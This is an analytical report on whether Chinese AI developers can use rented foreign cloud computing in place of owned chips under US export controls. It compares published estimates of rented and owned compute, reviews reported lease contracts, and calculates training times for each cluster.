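# Whether renting foreign cloud computing can replace owned chips in Chinese frontier AI training

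## What it would mean for rented chips to replace owned ones

Developers train frontier AI models, the most capable systems at any given time, in data centres that hold thousands of specialised chips, most of them designed by the US company Nvidia. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the best chips to China, so Chinese developers such as Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI cannot freely buy what their American rivals buy. For years, though, they could legally rent the same chips in data centres outside China. A non-Chinese company owns and runs the hardware, while the Chinese customer sends in its programs and data over a network and downloads the finished model. If rented chips can do everything that owned chips do, controls on shipping chips achieve little, but the controls still limit Chinese developers in any work that rented chips cannot do.

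### How a frontier model uses chips

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training and determine how the model predicts what comes next in a text. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model predicts each of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from those before it. After each batch of text, the training program measures the error, calculates whether to raise or lower each parameter to reduce it, and changes them all slightly. A run repeats this step many thousands of times over weeks or months.

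Each chip handles only a share of the batch and, because a large model does not fit in one chip's memory, holds only a share of the model. The chips therefore exchange intermediate results many times within a step and combine their corrections at the end of it, and one slow chip holds up the rest. So pretraining needs a contiguous cluster, meaning chips on one site, joined by a network fast enough for them to work on a single training run. Ten thousand chips in twenty cities, linked by the ordinary internet, would spend most of their time waiting. Google has spread single runs over several of its own data centres, but it used private fibre, which a customer renting from half a dozen small cloud companies does not have.

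In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs. A program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Much of the chip time goes into generating attempts, and a developer can spread that work over separate groups of chips because each group needs only a recent copy of the model. Updating the parameters still requires a tightly linked cluster, though often a smaller one than pretraining did.

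Alongside these stages, researchers run many small experiments to test data, designs and settings before the final run, which produces the released model. Most experiments fit on tens or hundreds of chips. Inference, which means running the finished model to answer users, is the easiest work to split up. One copy of a model occupies one or a few servers, and a company can add copies wherever servers are available, preferably near its users so that answers arrive quickly.

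### Measuring chips and training runs

US export rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000. Analysts often prefer the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a chip's peak speed as a multiple of the H100's. A B200 is about 2.3 H100e, so 2,300 B200s are roughly 5,200 H100e. Both units leave out memory and networking. The H200, for example, counts as one H100e although it has much more memory than the H100.

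The size of a training run is a number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), and a simple formula estimates it for pretraining:

FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more. Only active parameters count because many current models send each token through only a fraction of their parameters. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens needs 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Real runs often reach 30 to 45% of a chip's peak speed. At 40%, 10,000 H100s would finish this run in about 53 days.

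INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Tan (2026) judges that number enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too small to train a new one. If the chips ran at the speed of a B200 and the whole cluster worked on one run, they would finish the example above in about 100 days, but a run a hundred times as large would take more than 25 years. Tan's judgement about training therefore holds for the larger run but not for the example above, so it depends heavily on what size of run counts as "frontier".

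### Five routes to computing power

A Chinese lab can get computing power from older legal stock, licensed imports, smuggled chips, Chinese chips and overseas rental. Every source except rental gives it owned compute, meaning chips it has bought and controls.

The older stock consists of chips that Nvidia sold to China before each round of controls, including the A800 and H800, which it slowed down to stay within the 2022 limits. Chinese companies may keep using these chips, but the stock is ageing and no longer growing.

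For a while, licensed imports looked likely to dwarf it. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began reviewing licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 that go to users in China. It had previously presumed that it would refuse them. The new ceiling, set out in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), covers the H200 but excludes the B200. The department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies from December 2025 to May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to a House Foreign Affairs Committee count reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

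Few of these seem to have reached a Chinese data centre. Beijing wants its companies to depend less on US technology and withheld approval for large-scale imports. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that month that the company no longer ships them to China. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. That is a small fraction of the number the US approved, but 10,000 H200s in one cluster could complete the example run in under two months.

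Smuggled chips reach China through a grey market whose size outsiders can only estimate. The technology outlet The Information reported that DeepSeek had built a model with thousands of chips that smugglers took apart abroad and brought into the country, according to a November 2026 Straits Times survey of how China gets Nvidia chips. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called it far-fetched. Huawei is Nvidia's leading Chinese competitor but still trails it. The newspaper quotes Poe Zhao, founder of the publication Hello China Tech, as saying that training on Chinese chips usually takes more time and engineering.

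### From hourly hire to a purpose-built site

Rental arrangements have little in common except that the customer does not own the hardware. A researcher can rent from eight to a few hundred chips by the hour from a cloud company's shared pool and return them when the job ends. This suits experiments but seldom pretraining, because a provider has little reason to keep thousands of linked chips idle for a customer who may leave at short notice.

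Under a multi-year lease, the customer reserves a whole cluster and pays for every hour whether or not it uses the chips. Financially, this is close to buying the chips on credit. Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of the computing power now being built in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years, which is probably most of a chip's useful life.

The arrangement furthest from hourly rental is a site that someone else builds and owns for a single Chinese tenant. The owner is often a neocloud, a newer company whose main business is renting out AI chips. It can order the hardware after the tenant signs, and the tenant can help choose the chips and the network. Day to day, this may feel much like owning the chips. But the tenant cannot sell them or ship them to China, and it cannot keep using them if the owner, or a government with power over the owner, decides to stop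 it.

A lab can train frontier models without owning the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have trained leading models in data centres that belong to Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A Chinese lab that rents foreign computing is in a different position because its cloud provider must follow a rival government's export rules.

### Why Chinese companies cannot simply own the chips abroad

Alibaba has needed a US licence to buy the chips itself and install them in Malaysia since 17 November 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect. The licence requirement now depends on the buyer's headquarters as well as the destination. It covers any company that has its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters in China, including the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company. When BIS relaxed its policy on the H200 in January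 2026, it kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' sites in third countries, so a Chinese company had a better chance of a licence for H200s in Shenzhen than for the same chips in Johor.

In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. The rule had incorporated the headquarters requirement for the most advanced chips, and exporters began to wonder whether that requirement still applied. A year later, BIS said that it did in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *US Moves to Close AI Chip Loophole for China Firms Abroad* (2026) describes the earlier uncertainty as a potential loophole that may have led companies to export advanced chips to Chinese entities abroad.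 NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) notes that the number exported is unclear. BIS did not order data centres to switch these chips off. An unknown part of what looks like rented capacity in Southeast Asia could therefore be Chinese-owned.

One exception is a sale inside the United States to a foreign company's subsidiary, which is not an export. Tan thinks Chinese companies most likely still prefer third countries, because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home.

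Until November 2026, US rules controlled where a chip went and who acquired it, but largely did not restrict its use over a network. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that supplying computing capacity through a cloud fell outside the export rules. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. On 19 November 2026, its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the remote access rule for short, began requiring a licence for large-scale rental to Chinese companies. The legality of the earlier rentals is not fully settled, because Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that BIS also made "significant but contestable assertions" in the rule about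 the legal status of past deployments. The older licence requirement covers chips "for" a Chinese company, and the meaning of "for" is probably most open to dispute when a site was built for one Chinese tenant.

### Four tests for a substitute

Tan holds that cloud computing is more than sufficient for training frontier models, and also that INF Tech had far too little of it to train one. The two statements are compatible, because one concerns what the technology allows and the other how much of it a particular customer had. To call rental a substitute for owned chips is to make several claims at once, and they can come apart. Four tests separate them:

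1. Scale: does a frontier run fit? The total that Chinese companies rent does not settle this. The largest contiguous cluster that one of them can get has to finish the run in a reasonable time, say a few months.
2. Cost: is rental affordable against the alternatives? The fair comparison is with what a Chinese company would otherwise pay, for smuggled, licensed or Chinese chips, and an American buyer's price is beside the point.
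3. Workability: can a team in China run the cluster reliably? It has to get its data there, operate machines it cannot touch, and recover when they fail.
4. Continuity: will the cluster still be there next year? Labs plan one model after another, and a cluster that disappears halfway through a run takes months of work with it unless the lab has saved copies and somewhere else to resume.

A lease that does well on one test can do badly on another. A seven-year lease looks good for continuity and probably lowers the hourly price, but it can leave the customer owing years of payments if a government cuts off access in the second year.

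Rented chips can also add to owned ones without replacing them. A company with 10,000 chips at home that rents another 10,000 abroad has more computing power and may train a better model as a result, but the rented chips have replaced the owned ones only if they could have done the work alone. A large rental contract is therefore weak evidence of replacement unless one also knows what chips the company had at home and which work it ran in each place.

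The answer also depends on which work would move to rented chips. A final training run needs one big cluster for a few months, and the lab can prepare the data in advance. Moving all research and inference abroad would take far more chips in total, all year round, with staff logging in every day and users' data crossing borders. Rental could pass all four tests for the final run but fail them for the rest. A lab that pretrains in Malaysia and serves its users from Huawei chips at home has replaced owned chips only for pretraining, where a large cluster matters most.

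## Estimates of how much foreign computing power Chinese firms rent

Cloud companies do not publish how many chips they rent to Chinese customers. Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that a US agency was still mapping the trade in August 2026. Independent analysts have estimated the total from news reports, tender documents and company accounts. Three estimates from 2026 are between 670,000 and about 1 million H100e. The chips are spread across many data centres in several countries, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and smaller companies each rent only some of them. If a million H100e were all on one site, they could finish the example run of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in about half a day.

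### Three estimates of the rented total

The most detailed count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026. Its analyst Aqib Zakaria listed the foreign data centres that Chinese firms use and estimated a size range for each. INF Tech's Indonesian cluster got a narrow range because its chip count is public. The most uncertainty came from a ByteDance site in Johor, Malaysia, run by the US company Oracle. Zakaria added ranges for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia and for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. He then scaled up the total to allow for undiscovered rentals.

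Zakaria combined these ranges in a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value from each range, calculates the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The middle result was 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That range depends on Zakaria's own judgement about each site, so it can be too narrow if that judgement is wrong. A single piece of news can also change such estimates considerably. Zakaria's similar simulation of smuggling first gave 240,000 H100e for 2025. Zakaria revised it to 312,000 after news that executives of the server maker Supermicro had allegedly plotted to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

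For rental, a surprise of that kind would most likely come from the neoclouds. Zakaria had heard many stories of Chinese customers asking neoclouds for chips, but could not tell how many neoclouds had agreed. The four big American cloud providers would not disclose what share of their computing serves Chinese firms. Rentals by public bodies are easier to trace than those by private companies, which need not publish a tender when they rent from a private neocloud. Reuters found in procurement documents that Shenzhen University was using Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud, according to an article by Michelle Nie quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026).

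King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set a lower bound of 670,000 H100e and an upper bound of about 9 million. The upper bound starts from the roughly 20 million H100e of AI chips that the main US designers sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI produced this count, inferring much of it from Nvidia's comments on its earnings, analysts' estimates and the capital spending of large buyers. King subtracted sales to China and to companies that do not rent out computing, which left about 16 million, and then data centres reserved for US frontier labs, which left 11 million. The final reduction to 9 million appears to come from sorting through the buyers that Epoch groups together as "Other".

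The 9 million includes chips that American, European and Japanese companies were already renting, so it measures the size of the whole rental market and is weak evidence of China's share. King built the lower bound of 670,000 from rentals that journalists and companies have reported, and thinks the true number is probably close to it if the reports are accurate. The figure is therefore closer to a best guess than a strict minimum. The true number would be higher if some rentals are hidden, and lower if some reports treat planned sites as running ones.

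The third estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It put Chinese firms' rented capacity at about 1 million H100e in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which summarises a South China Morning Post report. The institute places about 75% of the 2026 capacity, or 750,000 H100e, in Southeast Asia, according to Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026). ServerNews lists the kinds of computing power in the forecast but does not explain how the institute estimated the rented part, so this figure is harder to assess than ChinaTalk's. The 2027 forecast also predates the remote access rule.

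ChinaTalk and the institute both estimate a million, but ChinaTalk's figure is for the spring of 2026 and the institute's is for the end of the year. If rental grew in between, as the pace of building in Southeast Asia suggests, at least one figure is wrong. ChinaTalk may have included chips that were not yet running, or the institute may have counted the same sites more cautiously.

### How rented capacity compares with owned chips

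ChinaTalk also estimated owned compute, so the rented share can be calculated from a single study. Each percentage below is that route's share of the combined central estimates.

| Route | Central estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
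| Overseas rental | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

Chinese firms get more computing power from rental than from any other single source, but the three kinds of compute they own total about 1.8 million H100e, nearly twice the rented amount. With the owned total held fixed, the rented share of all compute is a quarter at the low end of the rental range and a half at the high end.

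The figure for legal chip sales is the most reliable, because analysts can work out Nvidia's and AMD's Chinese sales from their public accounts. It leaves out the H200s that the US approved in 2026. The figure for Chinese-made chips is based mostly on shipments. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000, and Alibaba's chip arm, T-Head, is second with about 70,000.

King calculates that ChinaTalk's million rented H100e would raise China's computing power by at least 80%, whereas the table implies an increase of about 56%. Both percentages use the same rental estimate, but King probably left smuggled chips out of the base. An increase of at least 80% implies a base of at most about 1.3 million H100e, which is close to ChinaTalk's total for legal and Chinese-made chips.

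Smuggling is the least certain part of the owned total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate is a weighted blend of the results of two methods. The first, based on exports, adds up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100e. It then lowers the sum because some allegations may be false and raises it on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which gives about 530,000. The second, based on sales in China, multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, which gives about 700,000.

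Using Epoch's median smuggling estimate instead of ChinaTalk's lowers the rented share from 36% to 34%. Across Epoch's 90% range, the share ranges from 26% to 38%. Uncertainty about smuggling therefore affects the rented share less than uncertainty about rentals does.

It is not always clear whether to count a chip as rented or smuggled. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inspections of its sites found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. Epoch treats the missing 50,000, equivalent to up to about 111,000 H100e, as possibly smuggled. If they are instead in an uninspected data centre in Malaysia and used by a Chinese customer, they are rented. Adding one study's smuggling figure to another study's rental figure could therefore count the same chips twice.

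### Why the owned total grew in 2026

During 2026, Chinese factories added to the computing power that Chinese firms own. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips this year, equal to 880,000 H100e, which is almost as much as ChinaTalk estimates Chinese firms rent in total. Adding Huawei's output would bring ChinaTalk's total for owned chips to about 2.7 million H100e.

The Institute for Progress's estimate is higher. ServerNews reports it as 4.6 million H100e for all the computing power available to China in October 2026. If 1 million of that were rented, owned compute would be about 3.6 million. The extra 900,000 would have to come from other Chinese chip designers, further smuggling and licensed imports. The roughly 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong in November would account for two-thirds of the extra amount if the institute counted them as Chinese.

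Rental makes up 22% of China's computing power in 2026 by the institute's estimate, compared with 36% in ChinaTalk's count. The amount rented is the same in both, but the institute's total is larger. The institute expected the share to recover to 32% in 2027, with 2.8 million H100e rented out of 8.8 million. It also expected US-designed chips to provide about 65% of the 2027 total, or 5.7 million H100e. If nearly all the rented chips are American designs, rental would then supply about half of the US-designed computing power available to China.

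*Recursive Self-Denial*, a set of scenarios published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, allows a rough check. Rhodium estimates that the United States would have 12 times China's computing power in 2027 if it strictly enforced controls on rental and smuggling and ended H200 licences. With looser controls, the ratio would be about six or seven. If the American total is similar in both cases, the stricter controls would remove between two-fifths and half of the computing power available to Chinese firms. A rented share of about a third is consistent with this, because rental is only one of the three routes that the strict scenario closes.

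### How far the estimates are independent

All the analysts depend heavily on the same few press investigations, because cloud companies disclose so little. Their agreement on a million therefore does less to confirm the figure than agreement between independent estimates would. The Johor site is the biggest variable in ChinaTalk's simulation, King pays special attention to Malaysia, and the Institute for Progress places three-quarters of rented capacity in Southeast Asia. If reporters have overstated the size of the largest sites there, all three estimates are probably too high. ChinaTalk's multiplier would enlarge the error. If it were 1.5, for instance, an overcount of 100,000 H100e at known sites would add 150,000 to the total.

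The studies of owned chips also draw on one another. ChinaTalk took its figures for legal imports and Huawei chips from Epoch, as King did the starting figure of 20 million. For smuggling in 2024, ChinaTalk began with an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. Epoch borrowed their range for the number of dealers, and it thanks Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria for comments. Because of these links, the studies' results confirm one another less than separate measurements would.

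For the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino made a separate estimate based on how much computing Chinese AI services need, not on chip shipments. He and Zakaria compared results only after both had finished, and each had estimated about 2.8 million H100 equivalents.

Corvino estimated that inference for chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses needs about 237,000 H100e running continuously. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, so companies must install about 431,000. Training needs another 128,000, which brings the total to about 558,000. Corvino assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are at work at any moment, since others are in transit, awaiting installation or held in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million H100e.

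The last step divides by 20%, which multiplies the earlier result by five. The 20% comes from conversations and common estimates in the field. Using 10% instead would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million. The match with Zakaria's figure is therefore weak confirmation, even though the two estimates were made separately.

The two figures also cover different chips, since Corvino's 20% refers to chips that China has purchased, whereas Zakaria's 2.8 million includes a million rented ones. Taken literally, Corvino's result should be compared with Zakaria's 1.8 million owned chips, and then the two no longer agree. Some of the work in Corvino's list surely runs on rented chips abroad, but the calculation does not show how much, so it cannot confirm Zakaria's million rented chips.

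A reader of Zakaria's article suggested another check on the total for owned chips, though not for rented ones, using a Chinese government speech. The speech put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. One petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second. If the figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for owned chips. If it refers to 8-bit operations, it equals about 0.8 million H100e.

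### Why the rented share depends on the work

The 36% share is based on chips' peak arithmetic speed, which is a poor guide to how well they serve users. During inference, a chip first processes the user's whole question, a stage called prefill that uses its arithmetic units heavily. It then generates the answer one token at a time, a stage called decode. For each new token, the chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory again, so memory speed often limits how fast it can generate the answer, leaving the arithmetic units idle for part of the time.

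The estimated rented share depends on how one counts Nvidia's H20, which the company designed for China under the 2023 export rules. The H20 has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but very fast memory. ChinaTalk counts the roughly 1.5 million H20s that Chinese buyers probably acquired as only 224,000 H100e, yet it considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 for inference. If each H20 counted as one H100, China's owned total would rise from 1.8 million to about 3.1 million H100e, and the rented share would fall to about 25%. This adjustment is crude because it changes the weight of only one chip, but it suggests that Chinese firms depend less on foreign data centres for inference than the headline share implies.

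For large training runs, the adjustment goes the other way. An H20 is slow at the arithmetic that dominates pretraining, and Chinese chips often reach a smaller share of their peak speed than Nvidia's do because Huawei's software is less mature. Epoch expects about half of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 to be a version built for prefill, with slower memory than Huawei's previous flagship. Corvino writes that Chinese training clusters need the best chips in the country, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells.

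Rented sites in Southeast Asia, by contrast, hold many of Nvidia's newest chips. Without Chinese chips, H20s and AMD's equivalent of the H20, ChinaTalk's count includes about 670,000 H100e of owned compute and a million H100e of rented compute, so the rented share is about 60%. The true share for training is probably somewhat lower, because Chinese labs do some training on Huawei chips. However, ChinaTalk questions how many smuggled chips can work in large clusters, since Nvidia will not service them. If none can, excluding them as well would raise the rented share to about 80%.

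These adjustments assume that Chinese firms can use the rented chips for training. According to ChinaTalk, network delays between China and the foreign sites probably rule out large-scale training there, but one of its readers disputed this.

### What a national total says about one lab

A million rented H100e could consist of ten clusters of 100,000 chips or a thousand clusters of 1,000, but only the larger clusters would give a lab a site big enough for frontier pretraining. With H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, a cluster of 100,000 would finish the example run in about five days, if the software worked as well at that size, while a cluster of 1,000 would need nearly a year and a half.

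Europe has this difficulty on a smaller scale. In a RAND report quoted by Chip Briefing, Rafael Andersson Lipcsey and Maximilian Negele estimate European capacity at about 123,000 H100e at the beginning of 2026. That would be more than enough for the example run if the chips were in one place, but they describe the chips as scattered over clusters that are individually too small for frontier work. They think distributed training, which links distant data centres into one system, could soon make such chips usable. A Chinese lab combining rented sites this way would also need cooperation from several providers that may compete with one another.

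Corvino's estimate of training demand gives some idea of what a single lab needs. He, too, started with a national budget, about 298 million H100e-hours a year. He based it on the disclosed cost of training DeepSeek's V3 model, and raised that figure by half because he suspects that Chinese labs understate their computing. The example run needs about 12.6 million H100-hours, so the budget would cover more than twenty such runs. If training clusters are active for about four months a year, the budget requires 128,000 H100e, or one-eighth of ChinaTalk's rented total. Corvino divided the work among some twenty organisations. An equal split would give each 6,400 H100e, enough to finish the example run in under three months. China's training needs could have grown a good deal since V3 was released in 2024 without exhausting the rented supply. For most labs, finding several thousand linked chips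 in one place would be harder.

OpenAI alone had access to about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). ChinaTalk estimates that all Chinese companies together were renting only about 60% as much computing power a few months later.

The rented capacity is also unevenly divided. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025) write in *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* that ByteDance's partnership with Oracle made Johor the world's second-largest AI hub. The chips ByteDance has reserved count toward the national total, but a smaller lab such as Moonshot AI cannot train on them.

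## What signed contracts show about the size of rented clusters

Journalists and company filings have revealed eight leases that Chinese companies signed or tried to sign for computing abroad. The smallest cluster with a known chip count has about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the largest may have the equivalent of 250,000. At 40% of peak speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about a year and a half on the smallest and about five days on the largest. Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the models it released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP, so a run of that size is a reasonable test of whether a cluster is big enough for frontier training. ByteDance easily passes this test. Tencent passes if the chips it rents through a Japanese provider are all on one site. No smaller developer is known to have rented a cluster that would pass.

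### Where the chip counts come from

The best-documented cluster is in Glomfjord, northern Norway, and belongs to Nscale, a London neocloud. Nscale borrowed $105 million to finance 2,304 B200s there, and it filed the loan agreement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission while preparing to sell shares in New York. The agreement names a cloud services contract with Spring (SG). Dina (2026) points out in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* that neither the agreement nor Nscale's prospectus mentions ByteDance. Its identification as the tenant depends on the Financial Times, which reported that Spring is ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore.

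Nscale's other Chinese leases are less certain. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) reports that Tencent plans to rent about 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia, that ByteDance has leases in Norway and Iceland, and that Nscale had discussed a lease with Alibaba but apparently not completed one. The Tencent figure comes from unnamed sources who spoke to the Financial Times, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) labels the story a rumour for that reason. It is also unclear what the figure counts, because a GB300 module combines two AI chips with one general-purpose processor. Journalists usually count the AI chips, but if the 6,000 are modules, the cluster has 12,000 AI chips.

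Tan writes that Tencent had earlier, in December 2025, struck a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 B200s. Tan does not name the company or the data centre.

Tencent's biggest contract was reportedly a $7 billion lease of 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad, first reported by the Financial Times (Dina, 2026, *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal*). Neither company confirmed the deal or identified the chips, and Oracle's cloud offers AMD's AI chips as well as Nvidia's (Patrizio, 2026, *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent*). *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* (Downing, 2026) puts the hourly cost 43% below the standard rate for an H100, which could mean older chips or a large discount. Tencent would have used several Oracle data centres in Southeast Asia (Stan, 2026, *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent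 AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports*), so the chips would not have formed a contiguous cluster. Oracle cancelled the lease in November 2026.

The Wall Street Journal revealed two more leases, INF Tech's in Indonesia and ByteDance's in Malaysia. INF Tech's cluster had about 2,300 Blackwells, which the company used to train AI systems for finance and science, according to Tan. Clusters of this size may be fairly common. Huxiu reported that an unnamed Chinese company was renting about 300 servers in Malaysia in March 2025, or about 2,400 chips if each server held the usual eight. ByteDance leased B200s from Aolani Cloud. Zuhair's *NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China's ByteDance* gives no chip count but describes Aolani as one of Nvidia's top-tier customers, with priority when Nvidia allocates chips.

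ByteDance's site with Oracle in Johor is much larger than any of these but harder to measure. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which published the study by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, describes ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer. A forecast that drew on the firm's work put the two companies' largest joint cluster in Southeast Asia at perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. A B300 is a later Blackwell chip with about the same 16-bit speed as a B200, so this would be roughly 570,000 H100e. No contract or company statement confirms the figure.

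Moonshot AI's lease is the hardest to size. Huxiu writes that the company reserved a cluster of B300s in Indonesia for about $150 million and planned to start using it in 2027 at the earliest. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reported that Moonshot dropped the deal in the week the United States announced the remote access rule. Tencent's contract with Oracle came to about $14,000 per chip per year. At that rate, $150 million would rent about 2,100 chips for five years or 10,700 for one year. B300s probably cost more than the chips in Oracle's contract, so both guesses are more likely too high than too low.

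The table sets out all eight. A dash marks a detail that the sources above do not give.

| Tenant | Owner | Place | Chips | Term | Status, early December 2026 | Basis for the chip count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Oracle | Johor, Malaysia | Perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents | – | In use | Forecast based on industry analysts' work |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud | Malaysia | B200, number – | – | Access reported | – |
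| ByteDance, through Spring | Nscale | Glomfjord, Norway | 2,304 B200 | – | In use, but Nscale now needs a US licence | Loan agreement filed with US regulator |
| Tencent | Japanese cloud company | – | 15,000 B200 | – | Signed December 2025 | Tan's account |
| Tencent | Nscale | Indonesia | About 6,000 GB300 | – | Planned | Financial Times, unnamed sources |
| Tencent | Oracle | Several Southeast Asian sites | About 100,000, type undisclosed | 5 years | Cancelled November 2026 | Financial Times, unnamed sources |
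| INF Tech | – | Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell | – | In use in November 2025 | Wall Street Journal |
| Moonshot AI | – | Indonesia | B300, number – | – | Cancelled November 2026 | – |

*Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites Bloomberg for the licence requirement in the third row and says the requirement also covers ByteDance's lease in Iceland.

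These contracts account for very little of the million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent, unless the Johor forecast is about right. Without Johor and the cancelled Oracle lease, the clusters with a known chip count total about 60,000 H100e, or 6% of the estimate. Johor would add about 55% of the estimate.

### How long each cluster would need

To get the training time in days, one divides the size of the run by the number of operations that the cluster completes in a day:

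days = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × 86,400)

A B200 or a B300 performs up to 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the version of the B300 in a GB300 module performs up to 2,500 trillion. If INF Tech's 2,300 chips run at the speed of a B200 and at 40% utilisation, they complete about 1.8 × 10^23 operations in the 86,400 seconds of a day. At that rate, they would take about 559 days to complete 10^26 operations.

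The next table repeats the calculation for the other clusters and for two more training runs. The smaller run, at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is the size of DeepSeek-V3's. The larger, at 10^27 FLOP, represents a future run ten times the size of the main test. The figures are based on the assumptions that the chips in each row form one contiguous cluster and that, in the Oracle row, Tencent would have received B200s.

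| Cluster | DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10^24) | 10^26 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, 2,300 Blackwells | 18 days | 559 days | 15 years |
| Tencent and Nscale, 6,000 GB300s | 6 days | 193 days | 5.3 years |
| Tencent in Japan deal, 15,000 B200s | 3 days | 86 days | 2.3 years |
| Tencent and Oracle, 100,000 chips | 10 hours | 13 days | 129 days |
| ByteDance in Johor, 250,000 B300-equivalents | 4 hours | 5 days | 51 days |

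ByteDance's Norwegian cluster has four more chips than the figure for INF Tech, so its times are practically the same.

Developers usually want a final training run to finish within a few months, because a model that takes a year and a half to train is likely to be out of date by the time it is released. By that standard, 10^26 FLOP requires at least about 15,000 B200s, and the planned Nscale cluster is about half the size Tencent would need. Each of the five clusters could train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in less than three weeks.

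Utilisation changes these times by weeks or months. At 30%, the run of 10^26 would take 15,000 B200s 114 days, and at 45% it would take 76. Larger clusters tend to reach lower utilisation because more chips have to exchange results and more of them fail, so the times in the last two rows are optimistic. The four hours for DeepSeek-V3 in Johor are theoretical, because each of the 250,000 chips would get too little of every batch to stay busy. Some developers do much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which Blackwell chips process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. This can shorten a run considerably, but by less than half, because the chips still have to communicate and some steps need greater precision.

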